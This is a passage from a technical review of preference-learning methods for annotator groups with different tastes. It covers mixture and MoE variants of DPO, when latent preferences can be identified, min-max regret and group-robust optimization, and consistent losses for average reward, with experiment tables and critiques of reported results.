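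A simple fix is to score each expert's responses with its own r_k. This corrects the theorem's exponent, removes the added terms, and turns the loss into DPO weighted by responsibility, as in the M-step of EM-DPO. *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, a poster by Bohne, Polak and colleagues on the same project, gives a simpler loss that weights each expert's DPO loss by w_k(x) instead. But w_k(x) doesn't depend on which response is preferred, so sufficiently flexible experts would all learn the pooled preference.

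### Fixed weights or a gate

Mix-DPO sets each expert's weight to its average responsibility. MoE-DPO trains its gate to predict the responsibilities from the prompt, using the cross-entropy loss

−E[ Σ_k q_k log w_k(x) ].

The gate cannot distinguish between two annotators who disagree about the same prompt, because it receives the same input for both. It can learn only which experts suit which prompts on average.

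The trained system samples responses from π(y|x) = Σ_k w_k(x) π_k(y|x), so two users who enter the same prompt get the same distribution of responses. To personalize the responses, the gate would also need to take metadata u about the user as input and produce weights w_k(x, u). *Mix- and MoE-DPO* proposes this extension, which would leave the experts unchanged, but does not test it.

### Separate heads or separate models

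Each expert can be a complete language model, or the experts can share one model and differ only in the final layer, or head, which turns the model's internal features into word probabilities. For Mistral 7B, the model in the EM-DPO experiments, a head has about 130 million parameters, less than 2% of the total. Four experts that share all the other layers would need roughly 15 gigabytes, compared with 56 for four full copies. However, separate heads can only combine the same features in different ways. Training can also change the shared layers, but this affects every expert.

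Separate models require more resources but let developers add or replace an expert independently. They can also start from different reference policies. Under the corrected optimum, the experts would differ only because their reference policies differ.

### Movie reviews with three reward functions

The Mix-DPO experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned on IMDb movie reviews. The researchers sampled completions for 25,000 prompts and used software to generate preferences between them, although Bohne and colleagues list this under "human annotation" on their poster. The language model DistilBERT scored positive sentiment, and the text-processing library spaCy scored informativeness and grammar. The table gives average scores for completions of 10,000 test prompts.

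| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Shared model, mixture of heads | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Head 0 alone | 0.616 | 0.396 | 0.263 |
| Head 1 alone | 0.720 | 0.394 | 0.213 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.632 | 0.342 | 0.267 |
| Shared model, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Separate models, mixture | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 or 0.232 |

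The shared-model mixture improved sentiment and grammar, but informativeness fell from 0.363 to 0.326, a drop of about 3.5 standard errors. Each head alone scored higher than the mixture on informativeness, between 0.342 and 0.396. The mixture's score would also lie in that range if the system chose one head for each review, as the formula for the mixture policy implies. An appendix labels the result "Avg. Heads", so the experiment may have averaged the heads' predictions word by word. Blending styles within a review could account for some of the loss.

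Learning the weights instead of fixing them at one third raised the three scores by only 0.008, 0.008 and 0.002, all less than 1.5 standard errors. The grammar score for the separate models is 0.465 in the main text but 0.232 in the appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, since no single model scored above 0.243.

### How much did the experts specialize?

Head 1 clearly favored positive reviews, but heads 0 and 1 nearly tied on informativeness, so no head specialized in it. The responsibilities show even less specialization. Measured on comparisons from the reward function matched to each head, the average responsibilities ended near 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35, close to the 0.33 each head would have if none had learned anything distinctive, although *Mix- and MoE-DPO* describes a clear separation.

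One comparison can provide only limited evidence. If a head predicted a choice with certainty while the other two gave it a probability of 0.5, its responsibility would be only 0.5. To reach a responsibility of 0.35, the head would need to give the choice a probability of only 0.54. An average of 0.31 suggests that head 0 predicted its matched comparisons slightly worse than the other heads did.

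The heads' responses can still differ in style, because β shrinks differences between policies before they enter the likelihood. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a head could increase the odds of one response over another by a factor of 2.7 and still predict that choice with a probability of only 0.52. Responsibilities can therefore differ only slightly even when styles differ visibly, but such small differences give EM little information about which head should learn from which comparison.

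The experimenters knew which reward function had produced each comparison, so they could have measured how much Mix-DPO loses by having to infer it. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a suitable baseline, Multi-Action-Head DPO, which trains one head for each known objective on a shared model.

### Movie and book reviews

The MoE-DPO experiments added 25,000 preference pairs from Amazon book reviews to the movie data. The two domains represented two groups of users, but the reward in both was positive sentiment, so the groups did not disagree about what makes a good review.

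| Policy | Movie sentiment | Book sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| MoE-DPO, frozen gate | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| MoE-DPO, trainable gate | 0.639 | 0.734 |

The gains are much larger than the standard errors of 0.004 to 0.005, and training the gate helped with books. But before the main training, the researchers used labels to train the gate to recognize a prompt's source, which it did with about 65% accuracy, so the method did not discover the domains from preferences alone. Some of the gain could also come from the additional head. A control with randomly assigned prompts would have tested this.

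The poster adds an experiment with Llama 3.2 1B, in which GPT-4 simulated four user types who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. Bohne and colleagues report higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4o, but give no figures. None of these experiments used the preferences of real groups of people.

### Collapse and near-copies

Experts in a mixture can fail to specialize either because one receives nearly all the weight and the others stop learning, which is called expert collapse, or because they all stay active but learn nearly the same thing. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model with the same prompt-weighted likelihood as MoE-DPO and adds a penalty that pulls every prompt's weights toward equality. The penalty guards against collapse by keeping all the experts in use, but it also discourages the gate from sending different prompts to different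 experts.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found the second failure when they trained such models on human preferences from Reddit. They used five experts and measured how evenly the gate spread its weights, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. A mixture without penalties scored 0.996 and MiCRo scored 1.000. On the topics they supposedly handled best, experts were 0.4 points less accurate than the average expert in the mixture without penalties, and only 0.2 points more accurate in MiCRo.

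Wang and colleagues then combined three penalties. One encourages concentrated weights for each prompt, another encourages equal use of the experts across a batch, and the third discourages similar rankings of responses across experts. The evenness score fell to 0.157. The share of an expert's top prompts that came from its main topic rose from 60.8% to 84.8%, and its advantage on that topic rose to 5.6 points. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single reward model. The appendix to *Mix- and MoE-DPO* outlines a related schedule of penalties that encourage even responsibilities first and confident ones later, but includes no experiments on it.

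Even a sharply divided gate may separate topics rather than preferences. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and proposes multiplying an expert's weight by the difference between its rewards for the two responses. In one Reddit model, experts agreed with the full model on 93% of the examples ranked highest by this measure, compared with 78% of those ranked highest by weight alone. The fact that MoE-DPO sends movie and book prompts to different heads therefore does not by itself show that the heads have different preferences.

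### Gates with user context and tests on real annotators

MiCRo comes closest to testing a gate that uses information about what a user wants. After training the experts, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the gate on 50 examples for each of nine attributes, such as clarity or humor, with a description of the desired attribute added to the prompt. Average accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 78.4% for a mixture with fixed weights and 65.9% for a single reward model. But the descriptions stated the user's preference outright, and the researchers acknowledge that their settings were partly synthetic. Inferring a preference from someone's age or occupation would be harder.

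Two methods from 2026 used real annotators, but neither tested whether MoE-DPO can find groups among them. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used crowdsourced judgments of simulated robot movements to train a reward model with four experts. The model achieved the highest average score in all three benchmark domains, though not on every task. Its gate takes the movement as input rather than the annotator's identity, and it averages the experts' rewards instead of their choice probabilities. The experts therefore form a single, more flexible reward function, which cannot represent two annotators who consistently disagree about the same pair.

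*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026), which is a different method from Mix-DPO, keeps one policy and treats β as a random quantity that varies between comparisons, so it models how strongly people prefer a response. Because β is always positive, the method cannot represent groups with opposite preferences. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators, its two versions raised the win rate of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model from 51.1% to 59.6% and 62.3%, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the version that did better on PRISM lowered Pythia's win rate from 69.3% to 58.2%.

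## When hidden preferences can be recovered from the data

A mixture method may fail to find groups of annotators because it had too little data or because no amount of that kind of data would reveal them. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Whether hidden preferences are identifiable depends mostly on how many responses people choose between and on whether the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

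Chidambaram and colleagues study the question with a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · ψ(x, y). The vector ψ(x, y) lists known features of a response, such as its length or formality, and the vector θ holds the weight a person gives each feature. People differ in θ, and the goal is to recover its distribution in the population.

### One comparison per person

Suppose half the population has preferences θ and the other half has −θ, the exact opposite. Take any two responses, and let d be the difference between their rewards under θ. The share of people who prefer the first response is

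½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½,

because σ(−d) = 1 − σ(d). Every pair ends in a tie, whatever θ is. A population that disagrees bitterly about length therefore produces the same data as one that disagrees about formality, or one in which nobody cares about either. More annotators would not help.

The split doesn't have to be even. If 60% of people have θ and 40% have −θ, the first response gets a share of 0.4 + 0.2σ(d). A population in which 20% have θ and 80% are indifferent gives the same share on every pair. In general, the data don't change when indifferent people replace equal numbers of people with opposite tastes. If tastes follow a bell curve centered on zero, every taste is matched by its opposite, so every pair ties however widely tastes vary. Even an analyst who knew the distribution was a bell curve could not work out its width.

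### One choice among three

Having annotators choose among three responses can reveal differences in preference that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half the annotators give short, medium and long summaries rewards of −2, 0 and 2, and the other half give them 2, 0 and −2. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, as it would if all annotators were indifferent. Now suppose annotators pick a favorite from all three, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the rewards. Each annotator picks the length with their highest reward 87% of the time, medium 12% and the length with their lowest reward 2%. Overall, short and long get 44% each and medium gets 12%, whereas indifferent annotators would pick each length a third of the time.

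A single set of three responses still leaves some ambiguity. If 24% of annotators were indifferent and the others had rewards of ±3 instead of ±2, the medium response would also get 12%. Responses that differ more in length can distinguish the two populations. If the larger length differences doubled all the reward differences, the medium response's share would fall to 2% in the first population but only to 8% in the second.

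Economists met the same problem when they tried to infer consumers' tastes from the products they buy. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified*, proved that such choices determine the whole distribution of tastes without any assumption about its shape. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for language models, with four conditions:

- People choose among at least three responses. They need not rank the ones they reject.
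- The features of each response vary at least slightly in every direction around a point where all the responses are alike.
- A person's tastes are independent of the prompts and responses that the person sees.
- Extreme tastes are rare enough that the distribution's moments (its mean, variance and so on) determine it. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify.

A series expansion shows that a third response adds information about how much people's tastes vary. In a two-way comparison with reward difference d, the choice probability is 1/2 + d/4 − d³/48 + …. This has only odd powers of d, so averaging over people reveals the mean of their tastes but not the variance. For a response with reward u against two others with reward 0, the probability is 1/3 + 2u/9 + u²/27 + …, and the average of the squared term depends on the variance. If half the people have u = 0.5 and half have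 u = −0.5, that term adds only about 0.9 percentage points, and detecting it would take roughly 10,000 choices.

The theorem's assumptions also fit language-model training poorly. Developers can't adjust the features of a text in arbitrarily small steps, and a model usually learns its features during training instead of being given them in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to nonlinear rewards.

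### Two-way and three-way choices compared

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the argument on their simulated personality data, in which types P1 and P2 are exact opposites and each annotator makes one choice. For three-way choices, EM-DPO replaces σ(margin) with the exponential of the chosen response's implicit reward, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all three responses. The table shows accuracy on held-out choices.

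| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| Cluster-DPO, two-way choices | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| Cluster-DPO, three-way choices | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Separate DPO with known types | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2, but lowered it by 1.7 points for P3. The theory predicts this pattern for the two opposites. EM-DPO's accuracy was still far below that of DPO with known types, which also had more data.

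Part of the gain may come from the extra information in a three-way choice, which shows that the favorite beat two other responses instead of one, rather than from identifiability. Cluster-DPO, which does not infer types from choice probabilities, also improved slightly. Comparing three-way choices with twice as many two-way choices would help separate the two explanations.

The two-way results also provide a baseline for judging small differences in this table. Because P1 and P2 cancel in two-way data, no algorithm could learn from those choices that the two types exist. Cluster-DPO still scored about 0.545 for both types. Grouping annotators by the text they chose creates clusters with opposite tastes even when the choices are random, and each type is then scored on whichever policy suits it best. Three-way EM-DPO exceeds this level by a few points, and only that margin suggests that it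 recovered anything.

### Several choices from the same person

Recording which choices came from the same person also removes the ambiguity. In the population split between θ and −θ, suppose one group assigns the first of two responses a reward 2 higher than the second, and the other group does the reverse. Someone from either group who judges the pair twice, independently, gives the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person.

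Shirali and colleagues use linked pairs of choices to estimate how much annotators disagree. If s is the pooled share that prefers the first response, and J is the probability that a random annotator would choose it twice, the variance of the choice probability across annotators is J − s². Dividing this by the square of σ's slope at the average reward difference gives an approximate variance of the reward differences. A model trained on different questions answered by the same person can predict J, so developers don't need to ask the same question twice.

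The approximation is most accurate when disagreement is mild. In the example above, J is 0.395 and s is 0.5, which gives an estimated variance of 2.3, although the true value is 4. Even this estimate can't be computed from anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimizes an average loss over single comparisons can consistently estimate the variance, because the expected loss depends on the annotators only through s.

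Recovering each person's own θ takes much more. Chidambaram and colleagues form a matrix with one row per comparison, containing the difference between the two responses' features. If the matrix has full rank, meaning as many independent rows as there are features, the equations

θ · (ψ(x, y1) − ψ(x, y2)) = log(p / (1 − p))

have a unique solution, where p is the person's probability of choosing y1. With length and formality as the only features, one comparison that varies length and another that varies formality would do. Two comparisons that vary only length would leave the weight on formality unknown.

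The number of comparisons has to be at least the number of features. If the reward is linear in the 4,096 internal features of Mistral 7B, every person would need to make at least 4,096 comparisons. They would actually need to make more, because the equations use the probability p that a person chooses a given response, and a single answer shows only which response they chose.

### Why anonymous votes do not reveal the average reward

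A developer who wants one policy for everyone might not need the full distribution, only which response has the highest average reward. Anonymous comparisons don't determine that either. Suppose 20% of annotators choose X over Y 99% of the time, and the other 80% choose X about 38% of the time. The overall vote is tied, but X's reward minus Y's is 4.6 for the first group and −0.5 for the second, so X is ahead by 0.52 on average. Swapping X and Y gives a population with the same tied vote in which Y has the higher average reward.

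Shirali and colleagues prove a general version that doesn't depend on an exact tie and holds for any continuous model of choice. They start with any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a number γ, and add indifferent people until the original members make up 1/γ of the total. The average reward of every response stays the same, but the vote between any two responses approaches an even split as γ grows.

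For example, let the average reward difference between two responses be 1. At γ = 100, 1% of people have a difference of 100 and the rest are indifferent, so the better response wins 50.5% of the votes. It takes about 40,000 votes to put that share two standard errors above a tie. At γ = 1,000, the share is 50.05%, and reaching two standard errors takes about 4 million votes.

No fixed number of comparisons is therefore enough for all populations with the same average rewards. To beat guessing, an algorithm would have to return each possible ranking, when that ranking is correct, with a probability greater than one divided by the number of rankings. Since the data are nearly the same coin flips whichever ranking is correct, those probabilities would add up to more than one, which is impossible. Shirali and colleagues give two further proofs, one of which uses a version of Arrow's impossibility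 theorem from voting theory.

### Two annotators separated without labels

An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and made 40% of the judgments, the other liked hot coffee, and the dataset did not record who made each choice. A single model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator wanted. Training a mixture of two copies of the starting model, with tiny random differences to break the symmetry, recovered both annotators' tastes.

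Both results hold because they concern different tasks. The impossibility theorem concerns a single method that must succeed on every population, using an amount of data that can depend on the average rewards but not on how tastes are spread. Dumoulin and colleagues' model correctly assumed exactly two types, and these were not symmetric, because the iced-coffee drinker accepted a much narrower range of temperatures.

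Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry types is generically identifiable from anonymous comparisons if there are at least five responses and the vote share is known for every pair. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes generic identifiability, which allows exceptions of measure zero, from strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions apart from swapping the types' labels. Parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost surely avoid the measure-zero exceptions.

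Counting equations makes the number five plausible. With n responses, two types have 2(n − 1) free rewards in total, plus one unknown for their shares. Each pair of responses gives one equation, so four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine unknowns. Enough equations do not guarantee a single solution, so Zhang and colleagues used algebraic geometry to show that almost all parameter values lead to the same number of solutions, then checked one case by computer.

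The population split between θ and −θ is one of the exceptions. Real populations are unlikely to match an exception exactly, but recovering preferences from one that comes close can still take enormous amounts of data. This may partly explain why Dumoulin and colleagues' approach failed when they moved from coffee to language. They simulated two equally common annotators, one who almost always chose a short sentence over a long one and another who did so only 5% of the time, so the votes nearly canceled. There were also far more possible sentences than comparisons.

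Another reason the five-response theorem is hard to apply to language models is that it assumes annotators compare every pair among the same five responses, whereas preference datasets often contain only two responses to a prompt. Methods that work without annotator labels, such as Mix-DPO, must instead rely on similarities between prompts, a case the theorem does not cover.

A ranking provides more information than a single pairwise comparison. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by assuming that a person chooses a favorite, removes it and chooses again from the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier identification methods for mixtures of this model need at least three comparisons from the same type. A ranking of four responses supplies these even if the person is anonymous.

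*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that several kinds of incomplete ranking are enough to identify two types when there are four or more responses. For example, people can list their top three responses or choose their favorites from sets of two, three and four. Zhang and colleagues prove generic identifiability for choices from sets of three alone, also with at least four responses.

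Recovering more preference types requires comparing more responses. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) constructs two different mixtures of k types that produce the same distribution over rankings of 2k − 1 responses. With three types and five responses, even complete rankings from an unlimited number of people can therefore fit more than one mixture.

### How much users have to differ

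When the data do identify users, methods can avoid the full-rank requirement by learning a small set of features from everyone. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, analyzes models in which user i's reward is λ_i · φ(x, y), where the features φ are shared and the weights λ_i are specific to each user. Suppose the features are humor and detail, and every user weights them equally. The users' choices then reveal only the sum of the two features. A user who cares mainly about humor would help to separate them.

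Kang's condition is that users differ along every direction of reward that could change the best response. It holds whenever the users' weight vectors span the whole feature space. Kang measures performance by regret, the reward lost by not giving each user their best response. If the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current estimates stays below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, Kang proves that the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

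In a simulation with ten users and ten features, regret leveled off early in a run of 400,000 rounds. Kang did not simulate a population that fails the condition, and no such population seems to exist under the theorem's other assumptions, which include a finite set of users, a closed and bounded set of candidate models, and a minimum gap between the rewards of each user's best and second-best responses. An error in φ that leaves λ_i · φ unchanged for every user causes no regret, because each user's best response stays the same. Given the minimum gap, errors that change the rewards only slightly cause no regret either. Kang's theorem for training on a fixed dataset does not assume diversity, and the data needed grow only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy.

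Diversity in training users' preferences matters more for serving people outside the training data. If all training users weight humor and detail equally, a model can serve them all well but have no basis for serving a new user who wants humor without detail.

### Knowing the population and knowing the person

Learning how preferences are distributed across users does not reveal which preference each user holds. In the summary-length example, one three-way choice from each of many annotators, with enough variation in length, could establish that half prefer long summaries and half prefer short ones. An annotator who picked the long summary would have a 98% chance of belonging to the first group, but one who picked the medium summary would be equally likely to belong to either. If the rewards were ±0.5 instead of ±2, picking the long summary would raise the probability only to 73%. Recruiting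 more annotators would not change these probabilities. Identifying an annotator's group more reliably would require more choices from that person or other information about them.

Conversely, thousands of comparisons from each of five annotators may determine those five people's tastes quite precisely while providing almost no information about how common each taste is. A developer needs to know the distribution of tastes to decide which policies to train, and needs evidence about an individual user to decide which policy to give them.

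## Serving everyone with one policy when the user's type is unknown

A developer who has trained one policy for each latent type still has to choose which one to use for a new user. One option is to ask the user to judge a few pairs of responses and run EM-DPO's E-step on the answers. If two equally common types prefer opposite responses and each picks its preferred one 80% of the time, three choices that all match one type make it 64 times as likely as the other. Choices that both types would probably make provide much less evidence, so the developer should ask about pairs on which the policies disagree strongly. Chidambaram and colleagues did not measure how many choices a new user would have to make, and many users would prefer not to make any.

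The developer could instead pick a policy at random for each user or train a single compromise policy. Which works better depends on how much users like the compromise. Suppose half of all users give long summaries a reward of 4 and short ones a reward of 0, and the other half do the reverse. Choosing at random between a policy that writes long summaries and one that writes short ones gives every user an average reward of 2. A policy that always writes medium summaries does better than this if everyone gives them a reward of 3, and worse if everyone gives them a reward of 1.

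A single policy can make sense even when the developer knows every user's type. Shirali and colleagues mention cases where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. But any compromise needs a rule for weighing the types' interests, and researchers disagree about whether to protect the worst-served type or maximize the average.

### Minimizing the largest regret

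Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. The regret of type k is the reward its members lose because they get the shared policy π instead of their own policy π_k:

R_k(π) = E[r_k(x, y) for y from π_k] − E[r_k(x, y) for y from π].

EM-DPO has no separate reward model, so it uses the implicit reward of each type's policy in place of r_k. The unknown term that depends only on the prompt cancels. If the shared policy gives a type a higher reward than that type's own policy does, the regret counts as zero.

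The earlier MaxMin-RLHF method maximizes the lowest reward of any group, which can give strange results. Chidambaram and colleagues give an example with two users and three responses. The first user's rewards are 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the second user's are 0, 10 and 1. The max-min rule picks the third response, whose minimum reward of 0.02 is the highest. Compared with the second response, this gives the first user 0.01 more reward and the second user 9 less. Minimizing the largest regret picks the second response.

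Training starts from the reference policy, with equal weights on the K types, and repeats these steps:

1. Sample responses from the current shared policy and score them with every type's implicit reward.
2. Estimate each type's regret.
3. Multiply each type's weight by exp(η × regret), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to sum to one.
4. Update the policy to reduce the weighted sum of regrets plus the usual KL penalty.

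The worst-served type gains weight in every round until the policy serves it better, and η controls how much. Chidambaram and colleagues used 20 rounds with η = 0.01. With those settings, if one of four equally weighted types had a regret that stayed 3 above the others', its weight would rise from 25% to only 38%, so the other three would still have most of the influence on the shared policy. The experiments used a lighter version of the algorithm that avoids sampling new responses at every step. With about an hour for setup and 15 minutes per round, the full run would take roughly six hours on eight H100 GPUs.

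Another variant picks at random among the policies already trained for each type, without training a new one. It computes each type's regret, meaning how much that type loses under every other type's policy, then finds the selection probabilities that minimize the largest regret. This is a zero-sum game between the developer, who sets the probabilities, and an opponent, who picks the type that suffers most. Solving it takes little compute, but if none of the existing policies produces the medium summary that everyone would accept, the mixture can't either.

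### Worst-case regret in the experiments

The table compares the min-max policy with a uniform lottery over the EM-DPO policies and with pooled DPO. Lower is better.

| Dataset and method | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, min-max regret | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 |
| GlobalOpinionQA, uniform lottery | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
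| GlobalOpinionQA, pooled DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| MPI, min-max regret | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | 3.44 |
| MPI, uniform lottery | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |
| MPI, pooled DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |

Picking a specialized policy at random did worse than pooled DPO on both datasets, so a developer who can't identify users' types may be better off ignoring them. The min-max policy cut the largest regret by 46% compared with pooled DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, but by only 17% on the MPI personality data, where group 4 did slightly worse than under pooled DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the MPI result as almost halving the regret, which is true only relative to the random choice. They call the remaining regret of 1.73 on GlobalOpinionQA modest, but the EM-DPO policies' average reward margins between preferred and rejected answers in that experiment were only 0.85 to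 1.62.

It is also unclear whom these groups represent. Chidambaram and colleagues say that the GlobalOpinionQA columns are the four countries and that the third is Mexico. The MPI columns cannot be the simulated personalities, because there were only three and the table has four groups. They are probably the four types that EM-DPO inferred, with regrets computed from the rewards of the learned policies. If so, the table cannot show whether the inference itself failed. For example, if EM-DPO had merged a small group of annotators into a larger type, the small group's losses would not appear anywhere.

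### Group Robust Preference Optimization

If the dataset records each annotator's group, training can protect the worst-served group without inferring any types. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024), replace the average DPO loss with the loss of the group that currently fares worst:

min over π of max over g of L(π; D_g),

where D_g holds the comparisons from group g. (The method's abbreviation, GRPO, is also that of an unrelated and better-known algorithm, group relative policy optimization.)

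The algorithm keeps a weight α_g for every group. At each step it draws a comparison at random from the pooled data. It multiplies the weight of that comparison's group by exp(η × loss × N/N_g), where N is the total number of comparisons and N_g the number from the group, and rescales all the weights. It then takes an ordinary DPO gradient step, scaled by α_g × N/N_g. The factor N/N_g compensates for small groups being drawn less often. When only the policy's last layer is trained, Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss approaches its minimum at a rate of one over the square root of the number of steps.

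A group can have a high loss even when the policy serves it well. If the members of a group choose almost at random, no policy can bring their average loss much below log 2, or about 0.69. A group that makes the same choice 90% of the time has a minimum loss of about 0.33. The algorithm can therefore keep adding weight to the first group when there is nothing left to learn from it, while the second group's loss stays at 0.5. Regret avoids this problem because it compares each group's loss with the loss that the group's own best policy achieves.

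Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data from two groups with different rewards. It lowered the worst-group loss more than plain DPO or a simpler correction that weights comparisons by the inverse of group size did. When the groups differed only in size, the simpler correction did almost as well. In some settings, a version of the method overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than its non-robust counterpart did.

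The language-model test used Gemma 2B and GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It replaced the DPO loss with the identity preference optimization (IPO) loss, which discourages extreme reward margins by pushing each one toward a fixed target. Averaged over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than plain IPO. The second and fifth groups did worst, even before preference training. If the groups follow the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so giving small groups more weight would not have helped it.

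Every prompt in this test named the country whose opinion the model should give, so the test does not show how to serve a user whose type is unknown. It also ignored disagreement within each country by always marking the most popular answer as preferred. Ramesh and colleagues suggest clustering when the groups are unknown, but that would again require inferring types.

### The case for the average reward

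Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize the average reward across users. Adding a constant to all of one user type's rewards doesn't change that type's predicted choices, so a sensible rule for combining rewards should not depend on the constant.

Adding a constant to one type's rewards doesn't change that type's choices, but it can change which response has the highest minimum reward across types. Suppose type A gives responses X and Y rewards of 0 and 2, and type B gives them 3 and 2. The minimum is 0 for X and 2 for Y, so Y wins. If we add 5 to both of type A's rewards, the minimum becomes 3 for X and 2 for Y, so X wins. Y has the higher average reward in both cases.

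More generally, if a rule computes a response's score only from the types' rewards for that response, its ranking must stay the same when any constant is added to each type's rewards, even if the constants differ between types. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, this makes the score an affine function of the rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. An increasing function of such a sum would also meet the requirement, but it ranks responses the same way. Weighting every person equally then gives the average reward. Unequal weights are also possible, but Shirali and colleagues say they need a strong justification.

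### Correcting DPO for the spread of preferences

Ordinary DPO does not maximize average reward, because it treats the average choice probability as if it were the choice probability of an average annotator. Shirali and colleagues correct for the difference with one more term of a Taylor expansion. Where ordinary DPO predicts that annotators prefer a response with probability σ(h), with h the policy's reward margin, the corrected version predicts

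σ(h) + (α/2) · σ″(h) · V.

Here V is the variance of the annotators' reward differences, σ″ is the second derivative of σ, and α sets the strength of the correction. In theory, α should be 1, and setting α = 0 gives ordinary DPO. Estimating V requires at least two comparisons from the same annotator.

Suppose the reward difference between two responses is 1.8 for half the annotators and −0.2 for the other half, so the average is 0.8 and the variance is 1. Pooled DPO fits a margin of 0.64, and the corrected version fits 0.83, which is much closer to the average. The approximation becomes inaccurate when annotators disagree more strongly. In the earlier 70/30 example, where the average was also 0.8 and pooled DPO fitted 0.63, the corrected version would fit 1.46 even with the exact variance.

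Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only on a toy problem with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of annotator. The average reward was highest for responses on either side of the middle, but pooled DPO favored the middle. The corrected version favored the two sides at α = 1 and favored them more strongly as α increased.

### Learning only from unanimous comparisons

With richer data, a loss function can be consistent, meaning that unlimited data would lead it to the policy that maximizes average reward. Suppose one annotator from each of K equally common types judges every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that type u prefers the first response are exp(Δ_u), where Δ_u is the type's reward difference. The odds that all K types prefer the first response, rather than all preferring the second, are the product of these terms:

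exp(Δ_1) × … × exp(Δ_K) = exp(K × average difference).

We can therefore learn the average directly from unanimous votes. The consistent loss is −log σ(K · h) for each unanimous comparison and zero for all others, where h is the margin in favor of the response that everyone chose.

For example, three types might have reward differences of 4, −0.5 and −0.5 between the first and second responses. Two types lean toward the second response, but the average difference of 1 favors the first. All three types agree on only 15% of comparisons, and they choose the first response in 95% of those. The other 85% of the data would go unused.

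Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for direct methods, whose loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy. With more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must discard all comparisons on which the types disagree. The waste grows quickly with the number of types. Even if everyone were indifferent and voted at random, ten types would all agree on only one comparison in 512.

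A developer who wants both consistency and efficient use of data has to give up direct training. Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the average and then running ordinary DPO. This uses all the data, but it requires knowing the types and storing a model for each.

One experiment tested the consistent loss on Llama 3 8B with prompts and responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Three simulated user types preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Pooled DPO ranked 67.4% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward, and the consistent loss raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, changing the loss in the same way raised agreement from 89.6% to 93.9%. Switching from a policy to a reward model raised agreement by 22.2 percentage points with either loss, compared with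 4.3 points for switching the loss.

The experiment also avoided the main drawback of the consistent loss, which is losing pairs when the votes disagree. For every pair, the researchers redrew the three simulated votes until all three agreed. Real annotators can't vote repeatedly until they agree, and a fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of votes.

### Average against worst case

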